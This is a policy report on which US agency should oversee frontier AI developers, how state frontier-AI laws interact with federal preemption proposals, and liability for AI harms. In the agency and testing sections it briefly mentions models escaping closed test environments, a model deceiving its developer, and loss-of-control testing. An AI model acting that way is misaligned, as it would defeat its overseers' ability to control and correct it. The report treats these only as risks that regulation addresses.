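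That knowledge matters most for nuclear risks. American law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone creates it, so a private evaluator without clearance cannot check a model's bomb design against real ones. The laboratories can, and they also have experts on chemical and biological weapons. In mid-2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, named the Energy Department as one place where the government could test for such risks, according to Horizon.

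The Department of Energy has much less experience in regulating companies of this kind. Contractors run its laboratories, which also do paid work for outside clients. The department depends on AI developers too. In December 2025 it signed agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to collaborate on its Genesis Mission, which aims to speed up scientific research with AI. A laboratory that wants early access to a developer's best model may hesitate to report that the model is unsafe.

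Most of that $50 billion pays for weapons, science and cleaning up old nuclear sites. The laboratories could borrow experts from these programs for an urgent test, but Congress would still have to fund a permanent AI program separately.

### What the 1974 split achieved

Congress has faced this conflict before with the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a major predecessor of the Energy Department. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 told the AEC both to encourage a civilian nuclear industry and to regulate its safety. The AEC played down doubts about reactors' emergency cooling systems, but some of its own experts expressed those doubts at hearings that began in 1972.

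In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), giving safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and development to a research agency that the Energy Department later absorbed. Having the Energy Department regulate AI would therefore give a safety role to the department that inherited the AEC's development work, even though Congress had decided to separate the two.

The split did not immediately change how regulators behaved. Much of the NRC's staff came from the AEC. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that the AEC's promotional outlook still influenced the NRC, which had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. Supporters of nuclear power later complained that the NRC had become too cautious. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the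 benefits of nuclear energy.

This history supports separating promotion from regulation, but it also suggests that the benefits would be limited. Officials with no formal duty to help the industry can still sympathize with companies they deal with every day, or hope to work for them later. Published findings, outside review and rules on hiring are needed to address those pressures.

Given the NRC's later history, it is reasonable to worry that a regulator blamed for every accident will undervalue useful products. But an AI regulator can consider benefits without promoting the companies that provide them. The FRONTIER Act already calls for evaluators to weigh a model's benefits against its catastrophic risks, and a regulator outside Commerce could apply the same test.

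Separation is also easier now than later, because CAISI has a $10 million allocation and no regulatory staff to divide. The AEC, by contrast, had regulated reactors for two decades before Congress split it.

### The national security agencies and CISA

The NSA has some of the government's best technical staff for judging AI models' hacking ability. Horizon reports that the agency's AI Security Center already works with CAISI on evaluations. The June order lets the NSA's director decide which models count as covered frontier models. The agency's budget and staff numbers are classified, but money is unlikely to be its main limitation.

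The NSA's other work makes it a poor regulator. It breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, so it can benefit when software flaws go unfixed. The 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals in Britain, used a hacking tool stolen from the NSA. If the agency found a model with exceptional hacking skills, it might want to use the model more than restrict it. The Daily Signal, citing Axios, reported in April that the NSA was already using Anthropic's Mythos. The Pentagon, the NSA's parent department, was treating Anthropic as a supply-chain risk at the time.

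An intelligence agency is also hard for outsiders to check. A developer cannot effectively challenge a score on a test it is not allowed to see, and the public cannot tell whether the agency treated two companies alike. OpenAI and others have argued for keeping evaluations in a civilian agency. OpenAI has an interest in that outcome, since CAISI cannot compel it to do anything, but the argument also applies to a civilian agency with stronger powers.

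CISA is a civilian agency with close contacts in power, water and other critical industries. The June order made it a co-leader in developing the classified test of hacking ability, and the Kill Switch Act would let its parent department order a model shut down. CISA has a larger budget than most candidates, nearly $3 billion in 2025, but it lost about a third of its staff in a year, according to Horizon. Its expertise is in computer security, so it would need help with biological weapons or a model that deceives its developer. It seems better suited to warning hospitals and utilities about a dangerous model than to regulating the company that made it.

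### The FTC and a coordinator for sector regulators

The FTC has more experience than any other candidate in investigating technology companies and taking them to court, and it has no duty to promote them. It can already demand documents, a power the FRONTIER Act does not give the Under Secretary.

The Federal Trade Commission's lawyers and economists police mergers, scams and false advertising across most of the economy. For fiscal year 2026 the agency asked for about $384 million and 1,100 staff, fewer people than it had the year before. It has some technologists but no laboratory for testing frontier models and little experience with weapons. If Congress gave it responsibility for catastrophic risk, the FTC would have to build testing capacity and weapons expertise while keeping up its other work. It would be a stronger choice for rules on companion chatbots and AI agents that spend customers'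 money, which are close to its existing consumer cases.

Another option is to leave each sector to its current regulator and appoint a coordinator. This would disrupt existing oversight the least and use the expertise of bank examiners in lending and the FDA in medicine. The coordinator could notify every agency when a developer changes a widely used model. Regulators might then discover that the change caused the same fault at, say, 200 lenders.

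But coordination cannot give agencies powers they lack. When a model escapes from a test inside its developer's offices, no bank or hospital regulator has a clear reason to act. A coordinator in the White House would also have little protection from politics. Horizon observes that power there is informal and shifts quickly, and one likely coordinator, the Office of the National Cyber Director, has only a few dozen staff and recently lost some who worked on AI. Congress could instead place the coordinator in the agency that regulates frontier models, because it would have the information other agencies need.

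### A new agency without protection from dismissal

Before 2026, advocates of an independent AI regulator could point to a familiar design. Congress would create a commission of perhaps five members from both parties, with staggered terms, and let the President dismiss them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court had upheld that limit on dismissal for FTC commissioners in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935).

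In June 2026, the Court ended that protection in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case brought by Rebecca Slaughter, one of two Democratic commissioners whom Trump had removed from the FTC in March 2025. The Federal Reserve may remain an exception because the Court called it "uniquely structured" in 2025, but an AI commission would hardly resemble a central bank.

Congress can still create a commission, but it can no longer protect its members from being fired over a decision the President dislikes. If three commissioners voted to suspend a model made by a company the President favors, he could dismiss all three. He could also dismiss the members of an accident board modeled on the NTSB.

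A commission, unlike a single official, also needs a minimum number of members to act. After Trump dismissed a member of the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board had too few members to decide cases for most of the year. If a commission had to approve emergency orders, a president could block them by firing enough members and not replacing them. Congress could let the chair or a career deputy act alone when the commission has too few members.

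A commission would still have some advantages, since its members vote in public and can publish dissents, and the Senate must confirm permanent replacements. But the ruling makes other protections more important. Congress can write deadlines into law that companies or states can enforce in court. It can require the agency to publish its technical findings before political officials edit them. If the agency's head rejects a staff recommendation to restrict a model, Congress can require a written explanation to its committees within a few days. The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to justify issuing an order but not declining to issue one.

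Steady funding would also protect a new agency. The NRC recovers most of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates. If an AI agency needed $200 million a year and five very large developers shared the cost equally, each would pay $40 million. Developers in the FRONTIER Act's top tier spend at least $10 billion on AI over three years, so the fee would be at most 1.2 percent of their average yearly AI spending. Congress should set the fee formula, because an agency that negotiates fees with companies may offer them something in return. Even separate funding is not fully secure. The CFPB does not depend on yearly appropriations, but Congress still cut its funding cap.

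The usual objection to a new agency is that it takes too long. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after Congress created it in July 2010, and the Senate did not confirm its first director until July 2013. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened about three months after Congress passed the 1974 law creating it, because it inherited working staff from the Atomic Energy Commission. Congress could likewise build an AI office inside the Commerce Department and set a date, perhaps three years later, for it to become a separate agency. The original law would have to include that date, because the department, the companies and the relevant committees may grow used to the temporary arrangement before Congress acts again.

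### Who should test, write rules and enforce them

The fight in the Senate talks in September was also over who would run the safety tests, according to Stan. Klobuchar said that any agreement had to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Hawley and Blumenthal's Energy Department program competed with the negotiators' idea of Commerce Department auditors.

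In October, Cantwell and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, instead wrote a letter urging the administration to require safety standards and independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). They wanted agencies to test more rigorously for security threats and for attempts to escape closed test environments. The letter shows that government testing has Republican support beyond Hawley, but the administration could decline the request without breaking any law.

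There are good reasons to put testing, rule-writing and enforcement in one agency. People who have watched a model escape from a test environment will write better rules about test environments. Specialists are also scarce, and three separate agencies would compete for the same few hundred people.

The argument for separating testing from enforcement is that a developer may show its problems to a laboratory that wants to help fix them but hide them from an agency that can fine it. H.R. 9363 protects this relationship by prohibiting any government from regulating a developer's related activities with information the developer gave the center.

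That protection could prevent the government from acting on what it discovers. Suppose a developer lets the center test a model and supplies its internal records, and the testers find that the model can shut down a regional power grid. If the Commerce Secretary then issued an emergency order, the developer could argue that the order relied on protected information. The Secretary might answer that the test result belonged to the government, but the developer would reply that its cooperation had made the test possible. Congress could avoid the dispute with an exception for imminent catastrophic risk. If a separate law made testing compulsory, the government would also depend less on the developer's goodwill.

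The FRONTIER Act divides the work differently. Private evaluators do the testing, the Under Secretary writes the rules, and the Secretary alone issues emergency orders. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but does not need their agreement. The Attorney General and participating state attorneys general can sue developers that break the law. This gives several officials a chance to notice a problem, but it also lets each assume that another will deal with it.

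One agency should write the rules, issue licenses and review incident reports, because all three tasks require knowing how safeguards fail. Testing can be done wherever the right experts are. The regulator could ask the Department of Energy's laboratories to test for weapons risks and the NSA to test for hacking risks, while CAISI tested for loss of control. The FRONTIER Act allows the Under Secretary to form expert panels, but only to advise on evaluators' licenses. Congress could require the Department of Energy and the NSA to answer requests for urgent testing within ten days, well before a 45-day provisional order expires.

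The people who test AI systems should not make the final decisions about punishment. An official who has spent months investigating a company is not the best person to judge whether the evidence is sufficient. The FRONTIER Act leaves penalties to the courts, which is a sound approach. Only emergency orders need an exception, because they must be issued quickly.

### The same argument among the committees

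The choice of agency also affects which members of Congress control AI policy. In the Senate, the Commerce Committee oversees the Commerce Department and the FTC, while other committees oversee Energy, CISA and the NSA. Giving the work to the Energy Department would move much of the oversight away from the committee that Cruz chairs and that Cantwell is in line to lead. This could influence a negotiation even if neither senator is acting selfishly, because senators tend to trust the agency they know and whose officials they can summon.

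The House has also divided the subject between committees. It referred the FRONTIER Act to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to the House record for H.R. 9925. H.R. 9363, which creates a testing center without regulatory powers, came through the Science Committee. If both bills passed unchanged, the Commerce Department would have two new AI offices with separate heads and no clear rule about which one advises the Secretary on a dangerous model.

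Some senators want a single committee to coordinate AI policy. Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, called for a bipartisan select committee in September, as Keith reported in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (2026). In November, John Hickenlooper of Colorado raised the idea in a letter to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, the contenders for majority leader. The letter, published by Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026), describes a committee that would complement existing ones and have "the power and resources" to help the Senate keep up. Senate Democrats were still debating how to move quickly in the next Congress, according to the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).

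A select committee that could only hold hearings would draw attention to AI but leave the division of power as it is. The Senate Intelligence Committee, created in 1976, is a stronger precedent. It can send bills to the full Senate, and it reserves seats for members of other committees with an interest in the subject. An AI committee with similar powers could question Commerce, Energy and the NSA together about the same AI model. Setting it up would take time, because existing chairs would resist losing authority and new staff would have to learn the subject. The Commerce Committee can start sooner, which matters if the Senate hopes to pass a law early in 2027.

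Divided oversight also has drawbacks. The 9/11 Commission found that leaders of the Department of Homeland Security had to appear before 88 committees and subcommittees. Under similar oversight, an AI office of 100 people could spend much of its time preparing testimony.

A single committee does not guarantee tough oversight, however. From 1946 to 1977, Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had unusually strong powers over the AEC. Its members became some of nuclear power's most committed supporters, and they did little to correct the AEC's conflict between promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety. Rotating the members of an AI committee would make it harder for them to become as attached to the industry.

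### The candidates compared

No existing agency meets all the requirements. On current evidence, the quickest workable choice is a regulator inside the Department of Commerce with a Senate-confirmed head, funding from its own fees, no promotional role, and the right to call on the Department of Energy's laboratories and the NSA. It would still be open to White House influence, as would any alternative after the Supreme Court's ruling. Making it a separate agency later would at least remove the Commerce Secretary's control and the department's conflicting duty to promote exports.

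| Candidate | Power over frontier developers now | Technical staff | Classified access | Independence from industry | Independence from the White House | Money | Duty to promote AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce and CAISI | Export controls; testing by agreement | Skilled but very few | Some | Weakened by the department's commercial role | Weak; no permanent director | $10 million a year for CAISI | Yes |
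| Energy and its laboratories | None specific to AI safety | Strong, especially on weapons | Strong | Weakened by partnerships with developers | Weak | About $50 billion, mostly for other work | Yes, through its science program |
| NSA | None to regulate them | Strong on hacking | Strong | Fair, though it is a customer | Weak | Classified | No, but it wants capable models |
| CISA | Very little | Good on cybersecurity; lost a third of its staff | Good | Good | Weak; third acting director by June | Nearly $3 billion in 2025 | No |
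| FTC | Investigations and lawsuits over unfair or deceptive conduct | Strong on law, limited on testing | Little | Good | Weak since the 2026 ruling | About $384 million requested for 2026 | No |
| Sector regulators with a coordinator | Over particular uses | Strong in their own fields | Varies | Varies | Weak if the coordinator is in the White House | Varies | Some |
| New agency | Whatever Congress grants | None unless it inherits some | Congress must arrange it | Depends on fees and hiring rules | Limited, even for a commission | Could come from fees | No, if Congress omits it |

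## Dividing authority with the states and the courts

While Congress has debated which federal agency should oversee frontier models, three states have started to oversee the models' developers. A national framework must settle whether those states' laws remain in force, whether other states may go further, and what role courts play after a model has hurt someone.

### What California, New York and Illinois already require

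California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Center Forward (2026). Its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, also wrote SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. State bills then shifted from making developers liable for harm toward making them disclose how they manage risk.

In June 2025, New York's legislature went further by passing the RAISE Act, which would have banned releases that pose certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendments dropped this ban. They became law in March 2026 and brought the act close to California's, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*.

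Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, with SB 315, which adds a yearly outside audit. Dunne (2026) notes that no other US jurisdiction requires one, and thinks the three states coordinated their laws. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) gives 2028 as the first year for audits.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Start of 2027 |
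| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Largely the same | Largely the same |
| Main duties | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports | The same, plus a filing on ownership | The same, plus a filing on ownership |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
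| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None of its own | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $3 million for later violations |
| Keeping the law current | An agency recommends changes each year | A state office can write rules | No explicit power to write rules |

These laws produce disclosure more reliably than they produce safety. Bullock points out that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a short framework in general terms, and the state has no realistic way to demand more. Illinois audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which hardly exist for frontier models, and the developer pays the auditor. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the California law is hard to update and that federal agencies should have the power to set binding standards.

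### Ceilings, floors and implied preemption

The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. Congress can preempt, or displace, state law by saying so in a statute. Courts also find preemption where the statute does not state it. Under field preemption, federal rules cover a subject so fully that states have no room to add anything, as with radiation safety at nuclear plants. Under conflict preemption, a state law gives way if a company cannot obey both laws, or if the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one.

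An express preemption clause can set a ceiling, which stops states from adding to the federal rule, or a floor, which lets them add to it. The federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour is a floor, so an employer in a state with a $15 minimum must pay $15.

### The President's campaign without Congress

President Trump's order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to withhold some leftover broadband money from states whose laws it considered onerous, and asked the Federal Communications Commission and the FTC to look for ways to override state rules.

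The privacy group EPIC has contested each of these moves and argues that no president or agency can erase a state AI law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That claim is slightly too broad, because an agency's regulation can displace state law if Congress has given the agency power over the subject. But no statute gives either commission general power over AI models, and the Justice Department has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or an existing federal statute.

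Federal pressure can influence state law even without a court victory. The fight over Colorado's AI law reached the courts, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, and the state has replaced its law on algorithmic bias with one that Bullock describes as less onerous. It is hard to tell how much federal pressure contributed, since Colorado's own governor and businesses had wanted changes from the start.

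### Two state laws under each proposal

Congress has rejected the broadest kind of preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Later proposals are narrower, and two hypothetical state laws illustrate how they differ. The first would require a yearly outside audit of how frontier developers manage catastrophic risks. The second would require companies that offer chatbots to minors to check users' ages and keep the chatbots from encouraging self-harm.

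The June 2026 discussion draft would have barred, for three years, any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development included testing a model before release, so the draft would have displaced at least a large part of the audit law. It would have spared laws on what happens after deployment, including the age check. It is less clear whether the self-harm rule would have survived, because a court might treat it as regulating development if a company could comply only by retraining its model.

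Bullock expects courts to look at what a law does, however the state words it. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk, because the ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses, which federal law regulates. He believes the June draft would almost certainly have displaced both a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material and California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Roll Call reported that Representative Trahan's office agreed about AB 2013.

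The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, limits preemption to three subjects but sets no expiry date. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, or incident reporting. The act would therefore permanently displace the audit law.

The chatbot law would survive because the bill exempts laws that protect minors, and lists self-harm content and age verification among the examples. This exemption has no condition about developers, so a state could apparently even require them to retrain a model. A separate exemption for laws on the use of AI applies only if the state places no duties on developers concerning how they develop, train, evaluate or release a model. The bill also exempts generally applicable laws and rules for a state's own use of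 AI.

Trahan's November revisions and the SAFE AI outline would make the federal rules a floor, so both invented laws could stand if the audit law were at least as strict as the federal one. Strictness can be difficult to compare, since a state might require audits twice as often but accept less qualified auditors. Congress could avoid the problem by letting a state law stand whenever a developer can obey both it and the federal law.

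The White House wants one national rule, which would displace the audit law. The chatbot law would probably survive, because the December order said its proposal to Congress should spare child-safety laws. The effect of Anthropic's draft depends on how the company rewrites its clause on state laws.

| Proposal | State audit law | State chatbot law for minors |
|---|---|---|
| June discussion draft | Largely displaced for three years | Age check survives; self-harm rule doubtful |
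| FRONTIER Act, July text | Displaced permanently | Survives |
| Trahan's November revisions; SAFE AI outline | Survives if at least as strict | Survives |
| White House position | Displaced | Probably survives |
| Anthropic's draft | Depends on the rewritten clause | Depends on the rewritten clause |

### What the FRONTIER Act leaves to the states

Bullock suggested in July that Congress make a "one-to-one" trade, displacing state rules on transparency, auditing and incidents in return for strong federal rules on the same subjects. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this. Its clause displacing state rules is narrower than the June draft's and won over some of that draft's critics, but the wording leaves several questions open.

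If "new" means duties that a state adopts after the federal law, California's existing law would stay in force. If it means duties beyond those in the federal law, a state could keep an identical rule and enforce it with its own fines. The sponsors probably intended neither result, since they present the bill as a way to avoid a patchwork of state regulations, according to Ripon Advance. Congress could remove the word.

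The three subjects do not include safeguards. A state could not require official approval before a release, because the auditing clause covers certification and approval. But a state could arguably require every frontier model to have a working shutdown switch, or revive New York's original ban on releases that pose certain risks. Developers would argue that such laws conflict with the federal scheme, and courts might take years to decide. If Congress wants a single national decision on releases, it should write that into the bill.

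State whistleblower laws probably survive too, because the bill displaces rules on what a developer discloses, and an employee who contacts a regulator is not the developer. The July text does not protect employees from retaliation, so an engineer in California or Illinois would still have some protection under state law, while one in New York would have to rely on more general laws.

The FRONTIER Act would not require a laboratory with no revenue to have a safety framework or an audit. California's current law does not require them either, because its heavier duties also depend on revenue. California could now amend its law to cover such laboratories, but the Act would remove that option.

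### One rulebook or several

*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* told Congress that states had more than 1,000 AI-related bills pending, including over 130 in New York. Most bills never become law, and these cover everything from deepfakes to schools, so the total is a poor measure of the burden on frontier developers. Three states have similar laws for those developers. FPF's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes the scope of the California and New York laws as largely identical. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours meets the ordinary deadline in all three states.

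The cost would grow if many states passed such laws. If each additional law cost a developer $500,000 a year in lawyers and filings, laws in the other 47 states would add $23.5 million a year. That is at most 0.7 percent of yearly AI spending for a developer in the FRONTIER Act's top tier, but 7 percent for one that spends $1 billion over three years.

Thierer has a better argument about the power of large states. A developer cannot easily release one model in California and another in Nevada, so a strict California rule can in effect bind people in other states, who had no vote on it. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, add that the Constitution already forbids states to burden interstate commerce excessively. They would leave the national AI market to Congress and let states police harmful uses. They work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm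 that invests in AI companies. Their constitutional argument has been harder to win since *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms affected were in other states.

By contrast, the Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or consensus* reviewed state AI laws enacted from 2023 to 2025 and found growing agreement that could serve as a federal template. Frontier AI law supports that claim, since Bullock found that the June draft copied some of California's transparency provisions almost word for word. By then, state legislators had tried liability rules and bans on release, and had learned which version could pass.

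Permanent preemption would end these experiments early. Illinois's audits, for example, could show whether auditors find real problems and what the work costs, but the FRONTIER Act would cancel them before the first one if it became law in 2027. Three states passed frontier laws in just over nine months, while Congress has yet to pass one and might not soon revisit it if it did. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the current floor into "a federal ceiling".

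The federal government's advantage is capacity. Bullock, who opposed the June draft's preemption, argues that no state can match the Commerce Department's experience in writing complex technical rules. This is a good reason to have a federal regulator, but it does not require Congress to stop states from making their own rules. A federal floor could keep most of the benefit of uniformity if states had to accept a developer's federal incident report for any facts it covers. The developer would then write one report and send it to several offices.

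The FRONTIER Act also lets state attorneys general sue, which guards against a federal administration that ignores violations by a company it likes. But a federal suit over the same violations freezes the state's case, and the freeze ends only if a court dismisses the federal suit without a binding resolution on the merits. A U.S. Attorney General could sue, settle for a small fine and leave the state with no case to pursue. Congress could let the state object to the settlement before a judge approves it.

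### Compelled speech

Developers may also challenge disclosure duties under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel companies to speak as well as to restrict their speech. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in advertising. Laws that compel speech outside such cases usually face a much stricter test.

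The most relevant precedent concerns social media. California required large platforms to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies express opinions on controversial subjects. An AI developer could likewise argue that a safety framework forces it to take a position on how dangerous AI is, a question experts dispute.

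xAI raised a free-speech claim against California's AB 2013 in a December 2025 lawsuit. A federal judge declined in March 2026 to block the law while the case continued.

The compelled-speech objection is weakest against incident reports. A report that a model reached the internet at 9 a.m. on Monday states a fact about the developer's own product, much as an airline's accident report does. Test results are also mostly factual. The objection is stronger against a duty to publish an opinion on whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Congress could reduce the legal risk by asking developers for the tests they ran, the results and the safeguards they installed, and leaving judgments about acceptable risk to the evaluator. Sending some explanations only to the regulator might also help, though a confidential report is still compelled speech.

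### When the federal duty fails and the preemption stays

A successful challenge to the federal duties could leave the public with less protection than it has today. Courts generally remove the invalid part of a statute and keep the rest. If a court struck down the FRONTIER Act's transparency duties, the clause displacing state transparency laws might remain in force. That clause would then block new state transparency laws, even ones that avoided the constitutional problem.

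The same gap would open as soon as the bill became law, even without a lawsuit, because preemption would begin immediately while large developers would have a year to publish a framework. If the bill became law on July 1, 2027, a developer could take down its California-required framework that day and publish nothing until July 2028. The Under Secretary would have until late December 2027 to set up the system for incident reports. A supporter of the bill, quoted by Capitol Releases, wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready.

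One sentence could deal with both problems by preempting state law on each subject only while a federal duty on that subject is in effect and enforceable. If a court suspended the federal audit requirement, Illinois could resume its audits without waiting for Congress. Developers would lose some certainty but have less reason to challenge the federal duties in court, since winning would bring the state rules back.

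### What lawsuits can do

On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI; Florida had sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026), the complaints allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies. The company also faces more than a dozen private suits.

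Claims that a company misled the public typically rest on consumer protection laws that apply to every business, so the FRONTIER Act would still allow them. Attorneys general also have advantages over a family suing over a death. They can often seek penalties for deception without proving that the chatbot caused the death, and an arbitration clause in the user's contract does not bind them.

A private plaintiff usually has to prove that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused the injury. Product liability can be easier to establish, because the plaintiff has to show a defective design or a missing warning rather than carelessness. Courts disagree about whether software counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother's product liability claims against Character.AI over her son's suicide proceed, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's replies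 as protected speech. The parties later settled, so no appeals court ruled on either question.

Congress could set one liability rule for the whole country. The Durbin–Hawley bill would treat AI systems as products under federal law. In October 2026 a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Either approach would cover harms that no agency has thought to regulate, and could also cover models below the compute thresholds.

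### Harms that are hard to trace or too large to pay for

Lawsuits work less well when nobody can tell which injuries a model caused. Suppose criminals would defraud 10 of every 1,000 bank customers without a model's help and 15 with it. The model is responsible for five of the 15 losses, but no victim can show which five. The chance that the model caused any one loss is

(15 − 10) ÷ 15 = 33 percent.

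Civil courts normally require proof that the model more likely than not caused the loss, so all 15 victims could lose. A victim could win on statistics alone only if the model more than doubled the number of frauds. Records of what the model did would help victims much more, which is another reason to require logs. The developer would also argue that the criminal caused the loss. It might invoke Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from suits over what other people post, though that defense looks weak when the company's own model wrote the message.

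Liability is a weaker deterrent to catastrophes when the developer doesn't have enough money to pay for the damage. Suppose a company worth $20 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can lose at most $20 billion, so its expected loss is only $200 million. A $600 million safeguard that removes the risk would benefit the public by more than it costs, but the company would lose money by buying it. This is one reason to have a federal duty of care and licensed evaluators that act before harm occurs, even if liability law is strong.

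Compulsory insurance could narrow the difference. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, nuclear plant operators must carry insurance and, after a serious accident, contribute to a shared pool. Together these provide roughly $16 billion. In return, the law caps the operators' liability. A similar pool for frontier developers would give each one a financial reason to watch the others' safety. Premiums would be hard to set without reliable accident probabilities, and a low cap would bring back the original problem.

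A national framework could also weaken lawsuits by accident. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that FDA approval of a medical device blocked state suits over its design, because a verdict would impose a state "requirement" of the kind Congress had displaced. The FRONTIER Act also displaces any state "requirement" on its three subjects. A developer sued after a disaster could argue that a verdict for failing to warn the public about a catastrophic risk is such a requirement. The bill's exemption for generally applicable laws should defeat that argument, since negligence law does not single out AI developers. Congress could remove the doubt by stating that the preemption clause does not limit claims for damages against developers.
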